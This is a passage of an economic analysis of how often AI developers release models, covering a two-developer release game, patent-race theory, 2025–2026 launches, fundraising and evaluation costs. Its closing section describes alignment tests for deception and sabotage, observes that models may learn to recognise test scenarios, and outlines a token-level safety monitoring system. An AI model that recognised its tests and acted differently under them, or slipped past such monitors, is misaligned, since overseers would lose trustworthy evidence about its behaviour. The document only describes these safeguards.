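The left side is the value per year that waiting adds by improving the new model. The right side is the profit lost by waiting, less the interest saved by paying the release cost later. At first the left side is larger, so the developer holds back marginal improvements. The gains from waiting eventually flatten out, and the developer releases the model.

With the paper's estimates, a 60% profit margin and 10% interest, a developer with 27% of the market that followed this rule would wait more than a year and a half to release, then take almost all of the market. Real developers release far sooner. The rule leaves out rivals' releases and the developer's own later ones, so calculating a realistic interval requires a model in which the developer and its rivals both make repeated releases.

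### A game between two developers

Zhang and colleagues built such a model. Two identical developers share one research frontier, which is the best model either could release at the time. The frontier advances by 1.06 units a year. Each month, both developers decide simultaneously whether to release. A release costs a fixed amount and brings the developer's public model up to the frontier. Waiting costs nothing, but the developer's public model falls another month behind. Both developers know each public model's age in months, up to 36, and base their decisions only on those two ages.

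Buyers respond immediately, as the demand equation describes. When both public models are a month old, each developer has about 40% of the market, and models with downloadable weights have the remaining 19%. Developers keep 60% of their revenue as profit before release costs, and they value a profit one year away at 90% of the same profit today.

An equilibrium is a pair of rules for when to release, one for each developer, where neither would earn more by changing only its own rule. The researchers searched for one by working out each developer's best rule in turn until neither changed. In the table, the release cost is a percentage of the whole market's annual revenue, and the size of each step follows from the release rate.

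| Release cost | Releases per developer per year | Capability step, in units | Lead changes per year | Typical months since the rival's release | Planner's choice | Cartel's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 0.18 | 12 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.6% | 4 | 0.27 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| 0.8% | 4 | 0.27 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| 1–3% | No equilibrium found | | | | 6 | 1.5 to 2 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 0.71 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1.3 |
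| 6% | 1.2 | 0.88 | 2.4 | 5 | 4 | 1.1 |

When the cost of a release rises tenfold, from 0.4% to 4% of the market's annual value, each developer releases a quarter as often and takes steps four times as large. In a market worth $50 billion a year, the cost per release would rise from $200 million to $2 billion. At costs between 1% and 3%, the search for an equilibrium never settled, because each developer's best rule kept changing in response to the other's. The search covered only fixed rules, so an equilibrium in which developers partly randomise their releases could still exist.

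The two developers never release in the same month, and every release takes the lead. The set-up makes this almost inevitable, because a release always reaches the shared frontier and so passes the rival's older model. The developers can draw level only by releasing simultaneously. The game can therefore show how often developers would leapfrog each other, but not whether they would rather leapfrog a rival than match it.

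In Zhang and colleagues' data, leading developers release four to six times a year, as in the game with costs of 0.4% to 0.8%. SwiftAlerts' count of major models falls in the same range, at five a year for OpenAI and six for Anthropic. With point releases included, the 2026 rates are about eight and twelve, which would imply lower costs than any in the table. The researchers based their range partly on the cost of frontier training runs, $100 million to $1 billion, but a point release that reuses an existing base model may cost much less.

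### What a cartel or a planner would choose

The last two columns of the table show how often each developer would release if one decision-maker controlled both. A cartel, which maximises the developers' joint profit, releases less often than competitors do because part of what one developer gains from a release is revenue the other loses.

A planner also counts the benefit to buyers, who get better models than they pay for, and it releases more often than competitors at every cost level. The size of that benefit depends on how sensitive buyers are to price. Developers' profit margins imply that buyers are more sensitive than the main estimate suggests. In that case, the planner releases less often than under the main estimate, but still more often than competitors. It releases six times a year against their four at a cost of 0.6%, and three times against their one and a half at a cost of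 4%.

The planner's objective leaves out accidents, misuse and other harm to people outside the market, so it doesn't follow that society would benefit from faster releases. Suppose each release caused outside harm worth 3.4% of the market's annual revenue. A release that costs its developer 0.6% would then cost the planner 4%, and the planner would choose four releases a year, as many as competitors choose. If the harm were large enough, the planner would choose fewer. But if the harm came mainly from large steps, the planner might prefer small, frequent ones.

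*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* models states racing to adopt a military technology that could cause a disaster for all of them. Each state can give up some safety to perform better in the race. In the model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. States that learn they are close in capability cut safety drastically, while those that learn they are far apart compete less. AI companies compete for customers rather than military victory, but a steep demand curve also gives them a large reward for a small lead.

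### Older models of races

Economists studied leapfrogging in patent races before AI developers faced the same choice. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a 1983 paper by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, showed how a tiny head start can end a race. In its first model, two firms pursue one patent, and both would lose money if both kept going until one succeeded. A firm's chance of success grows with the time it has spent on research, and both work at the same speed, so the firm that starts first always has the better chance.

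The follower drops out immediately, even though it could still win by luck, because both firms can foresee what would happen if they continued. The leader would be first to reach the point where going on is worthwhile even against a rival. The follower would then have to quit, and whatever it had spent would be wasted.

Two changes bring competition back:

- **Research in stages.** A follower that finishes the first stage early can become the favourite and may drive the former leader out.
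- **Delayed information.** If firms learn of each other's progress one period late, a follower can catch up before the leader reacts. In this model, firms can advance by one or two steps per period, and the faster pace costs more than twice as much. Late in the race, tied firms both sprint, a firm one step behind sometimes sprints and sometimes quits, and a firm two steps behind quits.

As the delay in the second case shrinks to nothing, a tiny lead again becomes decisive.

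AI development meets the conditions for leapfrogging because models take several stages to build and developers keep much of their progress secret. But the secrecy is imperfect. IT之家 reports that Noah Faro, technical lead at the financial AI start-up Farsight, told CNBC that companies can guess rivals' plans from the supply of cloud computing and that news travels fast within the industry. *Preemption Games with Private Information* models races in which each firm's progress is secret and changes at random. These assumptions fit AI development better than full information does, and the paper finds a strategic reason for the common view that "big things happen fast".

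The prize in the patent models fits AI badly because winning the patent ends the race, whereas AI developers can keep selling after a rival passes them, and many buyers use several AI models at once. This helps to explain why small leads haven't driven followers out of the market. Three developers each held more than 5% of OpenRouter's paid revenue throughout the year to May 2026.

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models industries with two competing firms, neither of which can leapfrog the other. Advances arrive at random, but more often when a firm spends more on research. A follower needs one success to draw level, however large the gap, and a second to take the lead. The firms' joint profit is lowest when they are level, so both then have a strong reason to pull ahead. When advances are very large, level firms spend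 more on research than a follower does. When advances are very small, level firms and leaders spend about the same, and a follower spends more the further behind it is.

AI developers don't have to draw level with a rival before overtaking it. Aghion and colleagues note that their results would mostly hold if a follower's success gave it a small lead, which is closer to what happens in AI. Their prediction for followers differs from that of Zhang and colleagues, whose simulated developer almost stopped investing once it fell behind. One reason is that in Aghion and colleagues' model, a single success brings the follower level with the leader, so success is more valuable when the gap is larger. Which prediction fits AI better depends on how easily a developer can copy what the leader has done.

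Firms also choose how risky their research is. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which, in an endless race, the leader picks a safe technology and the firm behind picks a risky one because it has little to lose. In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2004), players can change the uncertainty of their progress but not its average, and they take risks when well behind and play safe when well ahead. In the two-stage model in *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the leader also invests more, while the follower is more likely to take the riskier of two paths that need the same effort on average.

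These results agree with the S-shaped demand curve, on which a fair bet raises a developer's average market share if its current share is below 50% and lowers it if its current share is above 50%. An AI developer can scale up a familiar method or bet on a new one. If the bet fails, it can keep selling its current model, which limits the loss and makes the bet more attractive. But a new method may produce less progress on average, which Anderson and Cabral's model leaves out.

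Competition can make firms wait longer to invest. Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, studied two firms deciding when to make an irreversible investment in competing research projects. In one equilibrium, one firm invests before the other. In another, both wait longer than a single firm with no rival would. This analysis fits the decision to start a huge training project better than the decision to release a model, because a developer can follow one release with another a few weeks later.

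### The launches of early September 2026

In the game, developers that release four to six times a year never release in the same month as each other. The first week of September 2026 is a useful test of this result, because four large developers launched within three days.

Most of that week's releases did not overtake the leader. The Chinese technology news site 钛媒体 reported scores on Artificial Analysis's index in its article *模型发布当天就过时*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on Tuesday, led with 66. On Wednesday, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 59, and Meta passed it about five hours later with Muse Spark 1.3. The public version of Muse Spark scored 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and a version limited to Meta's partners scored 62.

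Meta was catching up in small steps, although the argument from the demand curve implies that a developer in its position should either take a large step or give up. Its Muse Spark models scored 53 in July, 57 in August and 61 or 62 in September. Meta also competed on price. Artificial Analysis estimated that the public Muse Spark 1.3 cost $0.55 per task, against $0.95 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.23 for Claude Opus 5. Google's price for text produced by Gemini 3.8 Flash was about a seventh of the price for text produced by Opus 5.

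GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on Thursday, looked most like an attempt to overtake rivals. OpenAI called it the product of years of research and major investment, and it took first place on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with 62.7% on the standard set-up. Faro set it apart from the week's other releases, most of which he called point releases. But Fable 5, released in June, and Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July, both launched outside a cluster of releases, and they were the two recent models he thought had really changed the industry.

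Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at the University of Notre Dame, told CNBC that the timing was no coincidence, while Sam Altman attributed it partly to the end of the summer holidays. The game can't test these explanations, because its developers act only once a month, so they can't respond to a rival within days. They also have no reason to compete for attention.

Zhang and colleagues found that, over roughly 116 weeks, Anthropic's median frontier release came a week after a rival's. Rivals released 22 of the 30 frontier versions in that period, or about one every five weeks. If Anthropic had released on random dates, its median gap after a rival's release would have been between three and four weeks. Its releases therefore seem to have followed rivals' unusually closely, although eight releases are too few to rule out chance.

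No developer can train and test a frontier model in a week. If Anthropic was responding to its rivals, it must have had models nearly ready and chosen when to release them. The rivals' launches would then have had much more effect on the date of each release than on the size of the step.

### Whether a lead of a few weeks repays a long wait

By The Decoder's count, the typical lead on Epoch AI's index lasts about seven weeks. The leader changes six or seven times a year, which is less often than in the game's low-cost cases and more often than in its high-cost ones. But sales don't follow the index closely. Anthropic nearly always had the largest weekly revenue on OpenRouter up to May 2026, although the top developer changed eleven times.

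A rough calculation with the demand equation shows how little a developer may gain by waiting to release a larger update. Suppose it starts level with its rivals at 27% of the market, then releases nothing for fifteen weeks while they improve steadily. It ends up 0.3 units behind and loses an average of 7 percentage points of market share, or about 105 point-weeks. It then releases a model 0.3 units better than its rivals' and keeps that lead for seven weeks, which adds 19 points to its starting share, or about 130 point-weeks. The gain slightly exceeds the loss if buyers switch immediately, but this advantage disappears at the slower speed that Zhang and colleagues measured.

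Even this calculation rests on an assumption that favours waiting. To finish 0.3 units ahead, the developer that waits has to improve by 0.6 units in fifteen weeks, twice as fast as its rivals, or start with some unreleased progress. If its research only keeps pace with theirs, it loses revenue by waiting and its new model only matches theirs.

Longer waits do much worse. After a year without a release, the same developer would have lost more than 850 point-weeks. Even if it then took the entire market for seven weeks, it would win back only about 510. But a lasting lead could make up for a year's wait. Epoch AI credits GPT-4 with a lead of roughly a year, and a lead of 0.3 units for that long would gain about 970 point-weeks. The benefit of a short lead may also be larger than calculated, because a developer that drops to second place can still be ahead of most of its rivals.

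If the wait is about fifteen weeks, the release cost can determine whether the larger step pays. At a 60% profit margin, the 25 point-weeks gained when buyers switch immediately are worth about 0.3% of the market's annual revenue. A developer that keeps level with its rival has to make at least one release in those fifteen weeks, and even the cheapest release in the game costs 0.4%.

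## The publicity and fundraising value of a new generation

The calculations so far count only sales to buyers who are choosing between models. A spectacular release may also bring publicity, and with it people who have never paid for a model, researchers looking for an employer, and investors. If it brings enough of them, a developer could be right to wait for a large step even when the wait costs it customers. The argument has three premises:

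1. A new generation draws more attention than an update.
2. Attention brings users, staff or capital.
3. The size of the capability step earns the attention. A grand name on a small step would not, and neither would a steady run of small releases.

A developer can give any model a new version number, and it can release small updates as soon as they are ready. Publicity is therefore a reason to save improvements for a larger release only if people respond to the size of the improvement itself.

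### The launch of GPT-5

GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been an obvious leap, so people expected another from anything called GPT-5. Press reports in late 2024 described a large model, code-named Orion, as the intended GPT-5, but OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. On Epoch AI's index, Orion scored 11.4 points above GPT-4 but about 5 points below o1. Calling it GPT-5 would have meant presenting a new generation that was weaker than a model OpenAI already sold.

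OpenAI gave the name GPT-5 to a different model on 7 August 2025. The evening before, Sam Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*. At the launch he likened GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to an expert with a PhD. The comparison with GPT-4 suited OpenAI, because GPT-5 scored 23.8 points higher than GPT-4 but only 2.9 points higher than o3.

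Few users were comparing GPT-5 with o3, though. Altman said a few days later that 7% of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users had been using a reasoning model on a given day before the launch. Most of the others knew ChatGPT as GPT-4o, which GPT-5 beats by 21 points on the index, at least when it takes time to reason. Many of these users were angry, although they should have been the easiest to impress. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu on launch day, and users who liked its warmer manner protested until the company restored it for paying customers.

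The router that picks a model for each prompt also broke down for part of the first day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some bars in the launch broadcast's charts were the wrong height. A week later Altman told reporters that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" parts of the rollout. He also said that traffic from customers' own programs had doubled within 48 hours and that OpenAI had run out of chips to serve it.

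So the size of the step only partly explains the poor reception. OpenAI replaced the default model, removed the old ones and introduced a router on the same day, in front of the largest audience it could gather. The same mistakes would probably have drawn less notice if they had been spread over several ordinary updates.

### How a promised leap raises the standard

People judge a release against what they expected from it. A simple formula captures the problem this creates for a developer:

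publicity value = A × (x − e)

Here A is the size of the audience, x is the gain people perceive, and e is the gain they expected. A new leading number increases the audience but also raises the expected gain, and a larger audience makes a disappointment worse.

In a hypothetical example, an ordinary update reaches 2 million people who expect a 2-point improvement, and a new generation reaches 10 million who expect 8 points. Publicity value is the audience in millions times the improvement beyond what people expected. If the model is 3 points better, calling it an update yields 2 × 1 = 2, while calling it a new generation yields 10 × (−5) = −50. If it is 12 points better, the update label yields 20 and the new-generation label yields 40. With these numbers, the new-generation label has the higher value only when the model improves by more than 9.5 points.

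Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, give a rough measure of expectations. Before the GPT-5 launch, traders on Polymarket favoured OpenAI to have the top-rated model at the end of August. During the broadcast, the odds shifted to favour Google, even though GPT-5 was better than anything OpenAI had released before.

OpenAI's interim releases added to the difficulty because they had already delivered most of the improvement since GPT-4. But holding them back would have left OpenAI without a new model to sell for 29 months, and users would still have seen what rivals' models could do.

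After GPT-5, OpenAI chose version numbers that set lower expectations. In November 2025, it presented GPT-5.1 mainly as a warmer, more conversational model. It then kept the leading 5 through much larger gains and saved the next number for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have learned from the reception of GPT-5 to match a model's name to the size of the improvement, although it has not given that reception as its reason. It still made large claims for point releases, as Greg Brockman's presentation of GPT-5.5 shows.

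### Attention without a new generation

Some of the releases that drew the most attention were modest steps in capability. OpenAI built the original ChatGPT, released in November 2022, on GPT-3.5, a refinement of a two-year-old model, but anyone could now talk to it for free on a web page. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched o1. Within a week DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American download chart, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day as investors became alarmed by how cheaply DeepSeek appeared to have caught up. Two months later OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, an existing model, and Altman said that ChatGPT had gained a million users in one hour.

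Some new generations do attract wide publicity. GPT-4 was a large step and became famous at once. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, reviewers praised it so widely that Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI responded with a point release, GPT-5.2, less than four weeks after Gemini 3 came out.

A new generation probably draws more attention than a typical update, since journalists will not cover each of a dozen releases a year at length. But a new use, a low price or an unexpected developer can draw as much attention, and none of these requires a developer to hold back improvements for a larger release.

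### What attention brings in users and staff

The attention GPT-5 received did not visibly speed up ChatGPT's growth. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025, about 700 million in the week of the launch and 800 million in early October. That is a gain of about 48 million a month both before and after the launch, though the figures are rounded and growth might have slowed without GPT-5. The doubling of programmers' traffic is better evidence that the launch brought in business, but those customers were testing the model in their own software, and many would have tried it whatever it was called.

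Anthropic's accounts suggest that much of its growth comes from customers it already had. The company published its *S-1*, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, in October 2026. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) reports that the filing gives a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. Total revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 14.7 times the figure a year before. If both numbers cover the same customers and period, existing customers supplied about three fifths of revenue. Publicity may have first attracted some of these customers, but it is unlikely to explain the ninefold rise in their spending, which came from using the models for more work.

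There is less evidence about the effect on recruiting. In June 2025, two months after Meta's Llama 4 had disappointed reviewers, Altman said Meta was offering OpenAI researchers signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta replied that such sums applied only to a few senior posts. It hired several of OpenAI's researchers that summer. A weak release evidently does not stop a rich company from recruiting, though the company may have to pay more.

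### How share and bond prices move around releases

Two studies measure how financial markets move when developers release models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses OpenRouter data covering 380 trillion tokens from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers combined weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users into one measure of AI use, then calculated how closely each listed company's share price had moved with that measure over the previous 13 weeks. They ranked companies by this exposure and compared the most exposed fifth with the least exposed fifth around 65 release dates. Of these dates, 29 were for releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta or OpenAI, which the researchers call frontier providers, and 36 were for releases by other developers.

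| Measure | 29 frontier-provider releases | 36 other releases |
|---|---|---|
| Extra return of exposed shares over the five trading days after release | 1.7% | Smaller |
| The same, adjusted for known patterns in share returns | 0.9% (significant only at the 10% level) | Smaller |
| Highest cumulative gap, counting from five days before release | About 3.5% | About 2% |

Part of the rise around frontier releases came before the release date. Investors may have expected the launches, which would fit the idea that markets react to surprises and that a well-advertised launch contains few. Exposed shares also beat the least exposed outside frontier-release weeks, by 0.34% a week, compared with 0.60% a week over the whole sample.

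These results support the premise that releases by leading developers get investors' attention. They are much weaker evidence about dramatic releases, because Borri and colleagues sorted the events by developer, so a point release from Anthropic counts the same as a new generation from OpenAI. They also cite earlier research in which shares of highly exposed firms gained about 5% relative to others after the launch of ChatGPT. That is about three times the average for the 29 frontier releases, although ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. The comparison is loose because the earlier research measured exposure differently.

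The "exposed" companies also do not build frontier models. The most exposed company in the S&P 500 is AppLovin, which sells advertising software for mobile apps, and the travel company Expedia is near the top. The chipmaker AMD is among the most negatively exposed. If AppLovin's shares rise after an OpenAI launch, investors may expect AppLovin to profit from better models, but the rise is weak evidence about OpenAI's next funding round.

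*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) looks mainly at US government bonds, because long-term interest rates should respond if investors change their minds about future economic growth. It covers 47 model releases from late 2022 to August 2025, of which 24 were closed (the developer kept the weights private) and 23 were open (anyone could download them). From 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about as much around the median open one. With all 47 pooled, the effect was close to zero.

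Björkegren also tested whether the reaction depended on how good the model was, which comes closest to testing whether markets reward a large step. The reaction did not differ meaningfully with the model's user rating on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers, or with its distance from the frontier. This is only weak evidence against the premise, because the sample is small and neither variable measures improvement over the developer's previous model. The LMArena ratings also date from 4 August 2025, three days before the GPT-5 launch, so the most heavily promoted release in the sample could not have had a rating. The results for technology shares were too noisy to interpret.

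Both studies depend on release dates being unrelated to other events that moved the markets in those weeks. Developers choose their dates, and the windows around releases often overlap, although Björkegren's main method allows for this. Even if the estimates are right, they cover only listed companies and the American bond market. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout both sample periods, and how much they can raise depends on negotiations with a fairly small group of investors.

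### Funding rounds and release dates

Funding rounds are more direct evidence of what investors will pay for a developer. Anthropic's are the easiest to check because its S-1 gives revenue figures to compare with the valuations. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, reports that quarterly revenue rose from $376 million at the start of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The last column of the table shows each valuation divided by four times the revenue of the round's quarter or, for September 2025, four times the average quarterly revenue of that half-year.

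| Round | Raised | Valuation | Latest release | Quarterly revenue | Valuation ÷ annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5bn | $61.5bn | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a week before | $0.4bn | 41 |
| September 2025 | $13bn | $183bn | Opus 4.1, four weeks before | $1.7bn | 27 |
| February 2026 | $30bn | $380bn | Opus 4.6, a week before | $4.7bn | 20 |
| May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn | Opus 4.8, the same week | $11.6bn | 21 |

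Every one of these rounds came close to a point release, but this is weak evidence that new generations don't help with fundraising. Anthropic averaged one launch every 29 days in 2026, so any date in the year is likely to fall within two weeks of one. Investors also negotiate for weeks or months, and had probably settled most of the terms before the nearby release appeared.

Between March 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's valuation rose about 16-fold and its quarterly revenue about 31-fold. Investors paid less per dollar of revenue over that period, though the ratio barely changed in the last two rounds. Revenue growth can account for the whole rise in valuation without any contribution from publicity.

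The May round came after Anthropic had announced Mythos in April and withheld it from general release. Investors therefore knew that the company had a much stronger model than the ones it was selling, which may have helped keep the ratio from falling further. If so, Anthropic got some of the benefit of a leap in capability before the public could use the new model. Few developers could do this often, because people soon doubt announcements that aren't followed by a product.

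OpenAI's valuations don't follow its new generations closely either. It raised money at a valuation of $300 billion in March 2025, a month after GPT-4.5's lukewarm reception. In October its employees sold shares at a valuation of $500 billion, although critics had spent two months calling GPT-5 a let-down. Talks about that sale had become public days before GPT-5 launched, so investors agreed to pay the higher price after seeing how the launch went. By late March 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Files to Go Public* (2026). Its value rose by 70% in those six months, while all of its main models were point releases of GPT-5. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had put annualised revenue at more than $20 billion for 2025, compared with $6 billion for 2024.

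Investors sometimes fund AI companies based only on what they might achieve. In April 2025 they valued Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion, although it had no revenue and had not released a model. Since there had been no launch to attract investors, the valuation is better evidence of their confidence in founders and future research than of the fundraising value of dramatic releases.

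### What Anthropic told investors in 2026

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 on 1 June 2026, four days after it released Opus 4.8. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October and left the share price blank. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Most of that loss is an accounting effect of the company's rising valuation. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and when the notes became more valuable, it recorded the increase as a loss. In the second quarter it made its first operating profit, $974 million.

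Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, notes that models no more than six months old account for over 80% of Anthropic's current revenue. Fast growth explains much of this share, so the figure does not prove that customers rush to whatever is new. Revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third. If the models on sale in the first quarter had kept earning $4.7 billion a quarter and newer models had brought in only the growth, the newer models would still have earned 72% of third-quarter revenue.

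The filing is also evidence that customers probably change their spending soon after a new model comes out. Huxiu reports that 83% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from customers who paid by use. These customers can spend more or less from the first day of a new model, while those on a fixed subscription pay the same at least until renewal, whether the model is good or bad.

In its S-1, Anthropic discusses competition well beyond the next release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems take over the research that produces their successors. By this reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this, and that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Investors who accept the plan are paying for future capability as well as present sales. But the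 plan promises faster progress, which a developer can sell in large or small steps.

The same document contains many warnings that have little to do with model launches. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) counts about 94 pages of risks, including that the company's dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit sales of the company's most capable models.

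Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing to pay for the computing power it has agreed to buy, which Parekh puts at about $800 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be $80 billion a year, more than the company's annualised third-quarter revenue of $67 billion. Investors and lenders had provided $141.1 billion since its founding, nearly four fifths of it in the first half of 2026, and the company still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

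### Whether investors are paying for revenue growth

The alternative explanation for this fundraising is that investors pay for growing revenue and care about a new model mainly for the sales it will bring. If so, frequent releases would serve investors as well as customers, because they stop revenue from moving to rivals.

Professional investors describe their methods in these terms. PitchBook's (2026) scorecard for Anthropic gives revenue quality the largest weight, 25%. Capital efficiency, governance and the durability of the company's advantage get 20% each, and independence in computing gets 15%. None of the five categories is for the models, although their quality presumably affects several. Morningstar's analysts judged a possible $2 trillion valuation as a multiple of annualised revenue, in this case 31. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise said he would rather have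 the largest revenue than the largest data centre, in a December 2025 profile that Fortune (2026) quoted again when Anthropic submitted its draft.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew by 45%, after growing by 144% the quarter before. Parekh reports that some investors began to discuss a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion, where they had earlier talked of $2 trillion. That lowered the valuation from about 30 times annualised revenue to between 22 and 25 times, close to the ratio in May. Anthropic's launch of a new generation, Opus 5, in July did not prevent the fall.

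Capability still matters in this explanation, because it drives revenue. Mowshowitz attributes the slower quarter largely to Anthropic's models becoming weaker relative to rivals'. By his account, users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Other possible causes include a seasonal dip and complaints about how long Anthropic keeps data from Fable users. Prediction markets marked the company down by only about 4% on the news, which Mowshowitz thinks is because traders already knew about the difficult period.

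The size of an improvement seems to matter more than the model's name. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were point releases made ten weeks apart, but both were large steps within the Opus line. In the two quarters after Opus 4.5, Anthropic's revenue rose from about $1.7 billion a quarter to $11.6 billion. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 were little or no better than the best model Anthropic was already selling, even though Opus 5 had a new generation number, and growth slowed soon afterwards. A handful of releases can't establish a cause, especially since Anthropic was also improving its coding agent and adding computing power.

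## What frequent releases cost in testing and compliance

Even when a release brings only a small improvement, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, checks its protections, writes a report and sometimes waits for outsiders to finish their own tests. A developer that releases twelve models a year does much of this work twelve times, so it may prefer to save its improvements for fewer, larger releases. The strength of this incentive depends on the *evaluation overhead*, which is the money, staff, computing and calendar time needed to test and document a model, and on how much of the work a small update can skip.

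### What a release requires

A full release of a frontier model involves six kinds of work. Developers can reuse much of the preparation, but they have to apply it to each new model.

| Work | What the developer can reuse | What it repeats for a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests, for example in biology or hacking | Tasks, test environments and grading software | Running the tasks and interpreting the results |
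| Alignment tests, which look for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour | Scenarios, until models learn to recognise them | Running the scenarios and reading what the model did |
| Red-teaming, in which people try to make the model do harm | Known attacks and a pool of trusted testers | The search for new attacks |
| Outside evaluation | Contracts, secure access and the evaluators' own tools | Access to the new model and time to study it |
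| Safeguards, such as filters and limits on access | The systems themselves | Checks that they still work |
| A published report | Descriptions of risks and methods | Test results and the case for release |

Developers don't do all of this in full for every release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, describes testing that starts with evaluations OpenAI can run on every model. Some of these can show that a model has not reached a new level of danger. To judge whether a model has reached one, OpenAI also uses slower evidence, such as attacks by human experts and expensive tests by outside organisations. A slightly better model should usually need less of this slower work.

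Safeguards are the easiest part to reuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving its protections against biological and chemical misuse, which include filters, vetted access and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. A developer with such protections can apply them to a new model before knowing whether the model needs them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, while it was still working out whether the model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic noted that this assessment takes longer as models get closer to a threshold.

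### How much the testing costs

Developers publish very little about how much staff time and computing it takes to test a release, but outside researchers' test designs allow a rough estimate of the computing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied up to 12 models on seven sets of tests in programming, mathematics, medicine, general knowledge and hacking. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Each model tried each task five times, and on the five sets outside hacking it did so both with and without being told whether its answers were right. Each attempt could use 5 million to 100 million tokens, depending on the test.

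A model that used every token allowed in all seven sets would use about 73 billion tokens. At $20 per million tokens, the price that Tunguz gives for Claude Fable 5, that would cost about $1.5 million. The real bill would be lower, because many attempts end early and a developer can run its own model for less than the list price. But a full release involves many more tests, and people have to study the results. If 200 staff each cost $1 million a year, four weeks of their work would add about $15 million.

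These sums are less than a tenth of the cost of the cheapest release in Zhang and colleagues' game, which is $200 million if the market is worth $50 billion a year. Testing could be a far larger share of the cost of a point release, which may need much less training.

The computing bill for testing is likely to rise. Published evaluations have typically allowed about 16,000 tokens for each attempt at one of the medical tasks and a million for each mathematics problem, while McFadyen and colleagues allowed 10 million for either. Newer models usually made better use of the larger budgets, so a test with a small, fixed budget increasingly understates what they can do. A developer that raises the budget must also retest its older model to measure the improvement.

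The time that testing takes is harder to cut than the computing it uses. Before releasing GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries access for several months, according to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. OpenAI's launches in 2026 came 46 days apart on average, so a programme of that length would now run across several releases. It need not delay any of them, though, because much of the work can overlap with development, as it did for GPT-4o. The red-teamers tested successive versions while OpenAI was still training the model and adding protections.

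Some safety spending doesn't depend on releases. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI requires this monitoring when it uses reinforcement learning to train models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and when it tests those models with tools.

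Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that monitoring takes "a fifth of the machine". OpenAI's own figure is narrower, at roughly 20% of the inference computing that it monitors (inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights). The computing needed for monitoring grows with the amount of training and testing, so OpenAI would save little of it by releasing less often.

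### Release fees and delays

Testing can cost a developer money in three ways:

- **A release fee** is a fixed sum for each release, such as the cost of test runs and staff.
- **An overlapping delay** keeps a finished model off the market while the developer carries on with the next one.
- **A blocking delay** also stops work on the next model.

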